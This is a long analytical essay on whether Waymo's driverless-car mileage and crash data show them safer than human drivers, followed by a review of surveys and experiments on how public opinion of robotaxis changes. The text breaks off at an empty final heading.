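Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a single death to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. That distance seemed out of reach at the time. According to Waymo, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. This is enough to show a good deal about injuries, but still too little to show much about deaths.

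### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They took the human death rate as 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse is

$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, which adds up to about 22 million miles a year. The cars would have to drive for twelve and a half years without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone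 could not prove the cars safe before companies released them to the public.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, asked why anyone should assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A hundred thousand cars driving an hour each working day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo has taken a similar approach, with passengers' fares helping to pay for the miles. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, and the fleet added about 50 million more in the next three months.

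But Kalra and Paddock were writing about proving safety before release, and Waymo drove almost all of these miles after opening to the public. Passengers and other road users therefore bore the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence.

### Too few deaths to count

At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of RAND's standard. One death would raise that standard to about 435 million miles.

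*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found no fatal crashes in the reports that companies filed with the federal government on their self-driving cars between July 2021 and December 2024. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths for the period since, saying it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It includes them in the category "serious injury or worse". Waymo's percentages for this category imply three crashes in total, so its cars had been in at most three fatal crashes by June 2026, unless there were others for which it could not get a police report.

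The comparison also depends on which human rate one uses. The American road death rate was 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022 and has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). But a national average mixes different kinds of driving. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compared the 50 largest urban areas and found that fatal crash rates were 2.3 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. A company would therefore need 8.4 times as many miles without a fatal crash in Boston as in Memphis to prove that its cars are safer than local drivers.

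Waymo is more closely comparable to people driving on ordinary streets in the areas where it operates. In Teoh and colleagues' data, those drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The table shows how often a fleet no safer than human drivers would do this well by luck, assuming one death per fatal crash.

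| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance at RAND's rate (3 expected) | Chance at the local street rate (6 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1 or fewer | 21% | 2% |
| 2 or fewer | 43% | 6% |
| 3 or fewer | 66% | 15% |

If all three crashes in Waymo's worst category were fatal, the record would be only weak evidence that its cars kill fewer people. If only one was fatal, the evidence would be fairly good under the local comparison but poor under RAND's.

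### Plenty of injuries to count

Injury crashes are far more common. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, so 800,000 miles without an injury crash would meet the same 95% standard. Waymo's cars have been in enough injury crashes to compare the counts directly. They were in about 183, compared with about 1,024 expected at the benchmark rate, which is the 82% reduction the company advertises.

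Chance can't explain a gap that size. Allowing for random variation, the underlying figure behind a count of 183 probably lies between about 157 and 211, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. There were three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 expected, a reduction of 95%. With only three events, the range is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

These ranges hold only if the benchmark is right. Most serious criticism of the figures is about the benchmark or the data rather than the number of miles.

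### Which human drivers?

Waymo's researchers start with crashes that police recorded in the counties where the cars operate, and with official estimates of how far people drove there. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and then make two adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Waymo does much of its driving in dense districts, which have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. The researchers therefore weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

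The second adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports. Companies must tell the federal government about every crash with an alleged injury, but human drivers often don't call the police. Government researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human figure to make up for them. This estimate is national and could be wrong for San Francisco or Phoenix. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag goes off, and the reduction there is also 82%.

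The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done equally well, but it would look twice as dangerous when compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, America had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

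Both Waymo's total and the benchmark count crashes regardless of fault, so the company doesn't have to judge its own accidents. Waymo's total therefore includes crashes its software could hardly have prevented. Nearly half of its injury crashes, 88, were rear-end collisions. That was 48% fewer than the benchmark, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%, from 404 expected to 15.

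In most of the rear-end crashes, the robotaxi was in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second figure is uncertain enough that there may be no real difference. A robotaxi that brakes abruptly could help cause a rear-end crash even though the driver behind is legally at fault. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found no sign of this. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be standing still at impact.

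The latest peer-reviewed study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also accounts for the time of day. It used hourly traffic data to match 127 million Waymo miles, driven up to September 2025, with human driving in the same places at the same hours. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends were 2.7 to 6.2 times the average. Waymo does an unusual amount of its driving at night, so this matching raised the human crash rate used as the benchmark.

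| Crashes involving | Waymo compared with the matched benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 77% to 88% |
| An airbag going off | 86% fewer | 80% to 93% |
| Serious injury or death | 90% fewer | 78% to 100% |

But many of the people driving at 2 a.m. on a Sunday are drunk or exhausted. They belong in the benchmark if the aim is to compare robotaxis with actual traffic. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber would rather know how the Waymo compares with a sober professional driver, and the reduction in crashes would presumably be smaller. Waymo says that no public data on taxis and ride-hailing cover enough kinds of crash to make that comparison. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating the average human driver doesn't by itself make a car safe, since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

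### Checks by outsiders

Waymo's staff produced most of this analysis, and the company profits from a good result. It replies that the methods have passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations.

Teoh and colleagues did something close to that for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They discarded incidents that were not crashes, took place off public roads or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and at least two of the three researchers had to agree. They judged that only 22% would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases, since many were scrapes that a human driver would have ignored.

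This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, which is almost the same as the reduction Waymo itself reported.

The two analyses differ more within San Francisco, where Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, while the IIHS figures work out at 76% fewer. The injury rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's benchmark and only 1.27 in the IIHS one. The IIHS counted drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes, while Waymo concentrated on the parts of the city where its cars drive. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for its own routes, but the choice of benchmark can change the human rate fivefold, which is a good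 reason to have more than one team make it.

The IIHS study was not completely independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Jang tested the descriptions by having an AI model read them and decide which vehicle had hit the other, then comparing its answers with the damage recorded elsewhere in the same reports. In 26 crashes the damage indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model gave the same answer in only seven, apparently because the companies' wording misled it. Human readers might be misled too. But when Jang used only the recorded damage, he still found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

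Insurance claims provide another check, because they come from the other party, not the company. They also reflect blame to some extent, since people usually claim against whoever they think was responsible. Waymo cites two studies by Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

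The second study also answers the objection that Waymo's cars are newer than most and have better safety equipment. Waymo's property claims were still 86% lower, and its injury claims 90% lower, than those of human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. However, Waymo employees worked on both studies, so neither study does much to settle the complaint about authorship.

### Empty cars

A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has no one inside to injure. IIHS researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes, and the Waymo was empty in 31 of them. About four in five of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with just over half of the crashes with people on board.

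Jang tried to measure how much empty cars lower the injury rate in driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in his sample and 66% of the human ones. When he looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This comparison covers how severe crashes are, not how often they happen, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage comes from empty cars. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by as much as its injury crashes.

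Whether the effect should count as a bias is also debatable. If a city replaces a taxi and its driver with a driverless taxi, there is one fewer person who could get hurt.

### Freeways and new software

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company says it has too few freeway miles to analyse. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence against California's decision in November 2026 to take Waymo's cars off freeways.

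A more general problem is that the RAND calculation assumes the car doesn't change over the 275 million miles, but Waymo keeps changing its software. A safety researcher in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion agreed that this assumption is normally wrong. He thought it more realistic to ask how much a driving record adds to the confidence engineers had before releasing the cars, since nobody releases a car without other evidence that it is safe.

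Waymo defends pooling safety data across software releases by arguing that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as when they study automatic braking across several manufacturers. It uses separate tests to approve each new release. The pooled figure shows whether Waymo's cars have been safer so far, but it can't rule out that a future update will make them less safe.

Waymo could go further by publishing results for each version of its software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) identified three main versions in the company's crash reports between June 2025 and April 2026, when the fleet drove roughly 116 million miles in four cities. If each version drove a third of those miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 146 injury crashes over one version's mileage, which is plenty for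 a comparison. The expected number of deaths would be less than 0.5, so no version is likely to be in use long enough to measure its fatality rate.

The results have changed little over time, which offers some indirect reassurance. An IIHS study of Google's test cars, published in 2017, found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, close to the 68% in the latest study. The software, the cities and the number of cars all changed a great deal between the two studies.

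### Harms that are not crashes

A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine may do serious harm without touching anything. Most of the 55 incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded in 2023 would be missing from a count of crashes. So would a collision between two other vehicles swerving around a stopped robotaxi, because Waymo counts only crashes that involve contact with its own cars. Waymo does this because police data on human drivers leave out the same kind of case. But human drivers are less likely than robotaxis to stop in a junction, since they don't have to wait for remote guidance.

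By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars have avoided about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. To cancel that out, delays to ambulances and fire engines would need to have caused a similar number of serious injuries. This seems unlikely, but nobody keeps a national count of such delays, and one blocked ambulance could do more harm than hundreds of minor collisions.

### More cars on the road

Robotaxis could also do harm by adding traffic. Whether they increase crashes overall depends on how much human driving they replace. Waymo uses the wrong threshold when it argues that, because its cars prevent more than 80% of injury crashes, they would have to increase total traffic by over 80% before crashes rose.

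Waymo's cars have about as many injury crashes in 100 miles as human drivers have in 18. They therefore reduce crashes only if every 100 miles they drive replace more than 18 miles of human driving. For example, if robotaxis drove 10 million miles a year in a city where people had been driving 100 million, but most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the bus, human driving might fall by only 1 million miles. Traffic would then grow by 9% and injury crashes by nearly 1%.

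Robotaxis probably replace more than 18 human-driven miles for every hundred they drive, since many passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber or driven themselves. If so, Waymo is right that crashes have fallen overall, though for a different reason from the one it gives. Traffic jams and pollution could still get worse.

Some critics accept the crash figures but think robotaxis should be compared with public transport. Fitzgerald (2026) argues on the transport news site Streetsblog that investing in public transport would save more lives with fewer side effects. Waymo replies that cities need not choose, because private investors pay for its cars. Robotaxis may not compete with buses for city funding, but they do compete for passengers and road space. A better safety record for Waymo would not resolve this dispute, because it is about what cities should build.

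### Snow, new cities and other companies

Waymo's first results from Atlanta, which it added to its published analysis in June 2026, are encouraging. Over 8.6 million miles there, its cars were in about 7 injury crashes, compared with about 56 expected from the local benchmark.

Austin shows how misleading the earliest figures can be. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate there was slightly higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes in about half a million miles. So few crashes are consistent with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. After 21 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin was 84% below the benchmark.

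The size of the benefit depends heavily on how badly people drive. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies fairly little across its five areas, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore has its largest reduction, 90%, in San Francisco, even though its own crash rate is higher there than in Phoenix, where the reduction is 71%. In a city where people had only one injury crash per million miles, the same cars would reduce crashes much less.

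The Waymo and human data include almost no driving in snow, because none of the five areas gets much of it. Snow hides lane markings and lengthens braking distances, so millions of dry miles in Phoenix are weak evidence about Minneapolis in January. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars have driven only on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. Waymo could collect better evidence about snow fairly quickly, at least on injuries. If human drivers in snow have injury crashes at about the rate in Waymo's current benchmark, Waymo would need 800,000 miles without an injury crash to match them. Its present fleet drives that far in less than two days, though a small local fleet would take much longer.

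The record applies least to other companies, whose cars have different sensors and software. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in early driverless service in San Francisco, Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though each company had driven only about a million miles or less. Some strengths may be common to the technology. When Jang left Waymo out of his analysis, the remaining driverless cars still seldom ran into the vehicle ahead. But there were so few crashes that the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly half the rate at which they were hit.

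People outside driverless car companies can't easily work out their crash rates, because the companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) lists ten crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that were serious enough to report to the police. That would be an excellent record if Zoox's cars had driven 50 million miles, but a terrible one if they had driven one million. Teoh and colleagues want federal regulators to make every company report its miles by month, place and whether a person was supervising the car.

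## How opinion changes where driverless taxis operate

Despite Waymo's safety record, few Americans think driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 adults, only 7% said a driverless car was safer to ride in than one driven by an average person, and 65% said the human-driven car was safer. But in San Francisco, where hundreds of driverless taxis operate, two-thirds of voters polled in 2025 supported them.

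### San Francisco, 2023 to 2026

The San Francisco figure comes from polls commissioned by GrowSF, a local advocacy group. Its pollsters asked the city's voters whether they supported letting fully driverless vehicles carry passengers there. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares the answers from two dates:

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
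| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support rose from 44% to 67%, and opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The 2025 poll had 802 respondents. If the earlier poll was about the same size, the margin of error on the 23-point rise is roughly 5 points, so chance can't explain the rise.

The rise probably looks larger than it should, though, because the first survey, in September 2023, came just after San Franciscans had seen Cruise cars block North Beach and one collide with a fire engine. Cruise left the streets after its crash that October, so people questioned in 2025 were mostly judging Waymo. Some of the rise may be a recovery from an unusually bad month, or relief that the more troublesome company had gone.

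GrowSF attributes the change in opinion to familiarity, reliability and the safety record. When it asked 539 supporters for their reasons, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 18% said the service was dependable or efficient, 16% said it was safer than ride-shares and 12% said it was the way of the future. These answers show what supporters like about the cars, but not what changed their minds, since many may have been in favour all along.

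GrowSF also concludes that real-world performance won over the most vocal critics. Its polls can't show this because each surveyed a new sample of voters, so they measure the net change in opinion but not which people changed their minds. In a city of 100 voters, support could rise from 44 to 67 because 23 opponents or undecided voters became supporters and no supporters turned against the cars. It could also rise that much if all 56 opponents and undecided voters became supporters while 33 of the original supporters turned against the cars. The fall in strong opposition doesn't show that the fiercest critics were won over either, because they may have become mild critics while the mild ones became supporters.

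Some of the rise in support could also have come from people moving in and out of the city. Even if newcomers who all supported the cars had replaced a fifth of San Francisco's voters in those 22 months, and those who left had held typical views, support would have risen by only 11 points. Many of the people who stayed must therefore have changed their minds. To find out which ones, pollsters would need a panel, a group of people they interview repeatedly.

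A later poll suggests that opinion remained favourable after the power cut of December 2025, when stalled Waymo cars blocked junctions across the city. In the San Francisco Chronicle's 2026 poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% took a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings, according to an article republished by Mass Transit. Among people who took a side, 70% were favourable in both this poll and GrowSF's. The Chronicle's 42% is not directly comparable with GrowSF's 67%, because the Chronicle offered a middle option and did not ask whether to permit the cars.

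People who lived among the same cars still disagreed along political lines. Self-described moderates favoured them by 54% to 10%, while progressives opposed them by 30% to 25%. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, thinks progressives are naturally more suspicious of technology that threatens jobs. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, suspects that they generally mistrust corporations or dislike AI. If either is right, more good driving will do little to win progressives over.

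### Cities with the cars and cities without

Support is also higher where driverless taxis operate. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis, But Only When They Show Up* reports a survey of more than 3,000 Americans, in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% in Waymo areas were willing to let their children ride in one, compared with 12% elsewhere. Kothari attributes these differences to people seeing the cars in use.

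Waymo's cities may instead be 18 points more favourable because the company chose to start in large cities, where people seem keener anyway. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) asked 1,542 adults how likely they would be to try a self-driving taxi if one were available. In big cities 31% said "very likely", compared with 14% in suburbs and 3% in small towns. Some of that gap could come from exposure, since big-city residents are also more likely to have seen the cars. But it is wide enough that the whole 18-point difference might have existed before the first car arrived.

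In June 2026, 36% of people polled in Austin considered self-driving vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Waymo was carrying passengers in Austin before it reached the other two cities. The difference could be because people get used to the cars, or because Waymo went first to the city where people were already most favorable to them.

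The availability of driverless taxis has not been enough to win broad trust in Los Angeles, where Waymo opened to the public in November 2024. Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. Only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year, while 28% had used a service such as Uber. Just 9% considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

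Angelenos have little confidence in human drivers either, so that result is not as bad as it sounds. Only 12% felt safe using a ride-hailing app, according to LAist. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people distrusted Waymo's technology or the way other drivers would react to it. Driverless cars did better on personal safety, which crash statistics don't measure. Among women, 21% thought them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with a driver.

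To remove the selection effect, someone other than the company would have to choose the cities, preferably by lottery. Suppose Waymo planned to enter twenty similar cities and a lottery picked the ten that would get cars first. Researchers could interview the same residents in all twenty cities before the launch and a year later. If opinion improved much more in the ten cities with cars, the cars would be the likely cause, because only chance would have decided which cities got them.

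Waymo has commercial reasons not to pick cities out of a hat. The next best method is to compare changes instead of levels:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{city with cars}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{similar city without}}$$

If support rose by 15 points in a city with driverless taxis and by 5 points in a similar city without them, the estimated effect would be 10 points. Comparing the changes allows for support having been higher in the first city to begin with. It also assumes that support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both cities, which is less likely if the company picked a city where support was already growing.

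Kothari's figures lack an earlier measurement and GrowSF's lack a comparison, but national polling offers a rough one. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a March survey of 1,109 adults, 25% supported allowing driverless taxis in their own town. By May 2026, support had risen to 31%. That is 6 points in 14 months, compared with 23 points in 22 months in San Francisco. The dates and questions differ, so subtracting one rise from the other would be falsely precise, but a national rise that small can't account for most of San Francisco's.

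Denver could provide a better test than comparisons between San Francisco and the rest of America. In August 2026, before Waymo opened to the public there, pollsters asked 400 likely voters about riding in a driverless taxi. According to Axios' *Poll*, 58% had not tried one and were unlikely to, 32% were likely to, and 10% already had, presumably mostly in other cities. For the test to work, somebody would need to repeat the question a year after the launch and also ask it in a similar city that is still waiting for the service.

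### Why the country has not followed

Americans' opinion of the safety of driverless cars worsened during the years when driverless taxis began operating. Gallup asked Americans in 2018 and again in October 2025 what mix of driverless and human-driven cars would make the roads safest. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that the share who said all driverless cars fell from 18% to 13%. The share who said all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%, while the share who said all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%. But the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31% over the same period.

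In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Of those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

That difference is weaker evidence that rides change minds than it looks, because people who are already keen on driverless taxis are more likely to book one. Bishop's percentages imply that about 30% of the comfortable people had taken a ride, against roughly 3% of everyone else. Even if riding changed nobody's mind, the figures would be the same if comfortable people were about nine times as likely to ride. That ratio is high enough to suggest that riding does have some effect, but differences that large do occur between groups. In the Transportation Heartbeat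 of America survey, people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education, and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 65.

The Heartbeat survey covered 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 7% had ridden in a self-driving car, according to Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*. Nearly 72% of those riders would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of other people. Even if the rides had caused this whole gap, they would have raised national comfort by only

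$$0.07 \times (72 - 21) \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

This is probably the main reason national opinion has barely moved. A first deployment can change the minds of nearly everyone who uses it without noticeably changing the results of a national poll.

People who only live near the cars are a larger group, but still a minority. In YouGov's surveys, the share who said driverless taxis were available in their town rose from 11% in March 2025 to 19% in May 2026. If living near the cars greatly affected opinion, views in the West, which has San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, should have changed more than views in other regions.

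| Region | Very worried, 2025 | Very worried, 2026 | Enthusiastic, 2025 | Enthusiastic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 32% | 22% | 29% | 39% |
| Midwest | 31% | 35% | 23% | 33% |
| South | 31% | 33% | 30% | 30% |
| Northeast | 37% | 44% | 19% | 25% |

Worry fell in the West and rose everywhere else, which fits that prediction. But enthusiasm rose as much in the Midwest as in the West, even though the Midwest had none of Waymo's main cities. Each survey included only about 260 people from the West, so a change of ten points could be partly due to chance. The table is therefore only weak evidence of a local effect.

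People outside the cities where driverless taxis operate hear about them from the news or social media, which rarely mention uneventful trips. Americans everywhere could read about the woman a Cruise car dragged in San Francisco, but only people in a few cities could watch thousands of driverless cars pass without hurting anyone. This makes a fall in confidence since 2018 less surprising, because people then were judging predictions about the technology, and by 2025 they had heard of particular crashes.

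Opinion of driverless cars may have begun to improve since Gallup's last poll. YouGov found that about a quarter of Americans were enthusiastic about them in March and September 2025, and 32% were by May 2026. However, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026, even as more of them considered using it.

### Worries that remain

YouGov's two surveys also asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis. The share who chose technical malfunctions fell from 65% to 59%, and the share who chose difficulty with unexpected situations fell from 58% to 53%. Respondents chose most options less often in 2026, including the advantages, so the drop in technical worries may not mean much. The share who chose job losses for drivers stayed at 59% despite this general decline, and by 2026 it was level with malfunctions at the top of the list.

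In a late 2021 Pew survey of 4,631 adults, which researchers at UC San Diego later analysed, 85% already expected drivers to lose their jobs to driverless vehicles and nearly 46% expected a wider income gap, according to HealthDay.

Some people would refuse to ride in a driverless taxi however safe it was. In a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans, 53% were unwilling to use robotaxis, and 42% would still refuse if the cars were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Even being sure of perfect safety would therefore win over only a small share of the unwilling. When YouGov asked 1,002 adults in August 2025 to suppose that cost and convenience were equal, 78% chose a taxi with a human driver and 9% a driverless one. Like the opponents of genetically modified food, these people may be wrong about what they would do. But a preference for human drivers is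 a matter of taste and doesn't justify banning driverless taxis.

Riding in a self-driving car also seems to have little effect on how much control people want. Three in four respondents to the Heartbeat survey thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and the same proportion wanted to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in one were just as likely to want these things as people who had not. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 71% wanted tighter regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted looser regulation.

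Many doubters appear to be waiting for evidence. In 2026, only 7% of Americans thought a driverless car was the safer ride, but 30% thought it would be in fifty years. Most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*. Britons were the most wary nationality in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that people in Toronto were willing to let Waymo test its cars, but only with a human driver behind the wheel. California's permit system also starts with tests that have a human driver behind the wheel.

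### Experiments with first rides

Experiments can measure the effect of a ride more directly by questioning the same people before and after it. In late 2023, researchers in Guangzhou, China, gave a 40-minute ride in a commercial driverless taxi to 30 people who had never been in a self-driving car. Wang, Hu and colleagues report in *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* that trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to use and pay for such taxis rose by 0.69 points among the 20 men, but did not clearly rise among the 10 women.

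A change in the question's wording may account for some of the increase. Before the ride, passengers rated whether they would feel safe in a self-driving car, and afterwards they rated whether they had felt safe in this one. After a smooth trip, someone could truthfully give a higher rating without expecting to feel any safer on the next. Two experimenters also sat in the car throughout, which must have made the trip less unnerving than riding alone.

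Other experiments used cars that still needed a driver. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021), in *Does a Test Ride Influence Attitude towards Autonomous Vehicles?*, gave 27 people a ride in a car that steered and braked by itself under human supervision. Attitudes improved significantly, and most among people who were anxious about technology. This last finding would be important if it held up, because demonstrations need to reach anxious people. But it rests on a correlation of 0.42 in a small sample, one of 30 correlations the paper lists. One or two of those 30 would look significant by chance.

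In Germany, 30 people tried a Mercedes that drives itself in slow motorway traffic and asks the driver to take over when necessary. Their trust in the system rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023, *Acceptance and Trust*). The effect size was 1.13, and anything above 0.8 usually counts as large. They also expected more from the system after trying it, but their ratings of the car's safety rose only from 4.43 to 4.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

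Most people will meet driverless taxis as pedestrians or drivers before they ride in one. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, paid 33 people in China to spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road with no traffic light, in an area where robotaxis operate. One self-driving car drove back and forth over the crossing throughout, with a safety driver who never intervened. Trust rose overall, and it rose more among people who said they felt safe crossing in front of such cars. But the researchers asked about that feeling only after the experiment, so growing trust may have caused it. The timing of the questionnaire had no significant effect by itself in their model, and they don't report the average increase in trust.

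People who admitted to careless habits on foot, such as crossing without looking, trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because they had repeatedly made mistakes around the cars without coming to harm. That trust could be dangerous on a street where most vehicles still have human drivers. Batur and Pendyala similarly found that people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to say they would more willingly cross in front of one than in front of a human driver.

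### Bad rides

The cars behaved well in all of the Chinese trials, so those results show the effect of a good ride. In *Before and after riding*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 161 people before and after they rode an automated shuttle on an open road in Dunedin, Florida. They also recorded how the shuttle performed, including each time it braked abruptly. People who had an unsatisfactory ride came away with a worse opinion of automated shuttles.

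Sudden braking made riders more worried about driving near a shuttle than about riding in one again. This was reasonable, because a driver following a shuttle that stops without warning might run into it. Overall, attitudes to meeting the shuttles as a driver or pedestrian worsened more than attitudes to riding in them.

A failure doesn't always reduce trust. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite earlier research in which cars asked drivers to take over without explaining why, and the drivers did not become less accepting. The effect presumably depends largely on whether the passenger feels in danger or only inconvenienced. Still, the Dunedin result is a good reason not to show people a technology before it is ready. Trial organisers often hope to improve public attitudes, but a jerky shuttle can make them worse.

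### What the ride experiments leave out

The experiments have several weaknesses. Their participants were volunteers, and people who refuse to ride in a driverless car are unlikely to sign up for a study that requires it. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 33% of Americans said they definitely would not ride in one. The Guangzhou passengers were between 18 and 36 years old, and the German drivers were mostly already keen on technology. Pony.ai, whose taxis the Guangzhou passengers rode in, helped with both Chinese studies, though the researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

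The before-and-after comparisons also had no control group of people who answered the questions twice without taking a ride. People who have just enjoyed a free trip with the researchers may give the answers they think the researchers want. The researchers asked their final questions right after the ride, while it was fresh in people's minds, so the studies don't show whether the extra trust was still there a month later, or after news of a crash.

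A company or a city could fix most of this cheaply by giving free rides to people chosen at random. Suppose researchers survey 2,000 residents and send vouchers to half of them. Over the next three months, 60% of those with vouchers take a ride, and so do 10% of those without. Six months later, 30% of the voucher group and 20% of the other group say they are comfortable in a driverless car. The researchers should compare everyone who got a voucher with everyone who didn't, including the people who threw theirs away, because dropping them would bring the selection effect back. The vouchers caused an extra 50% of people to ride and raised comfort by 10 points, so the effect on each person persuaded to ride is about

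$$\frac{30 - 20}{0.60 - 0.10} = 20 \text{ points}$$

Even this would not show how opinion changes among people who would turn down a free ride. Their opinions depend on what they see on the street and hear from others.

### What friends say

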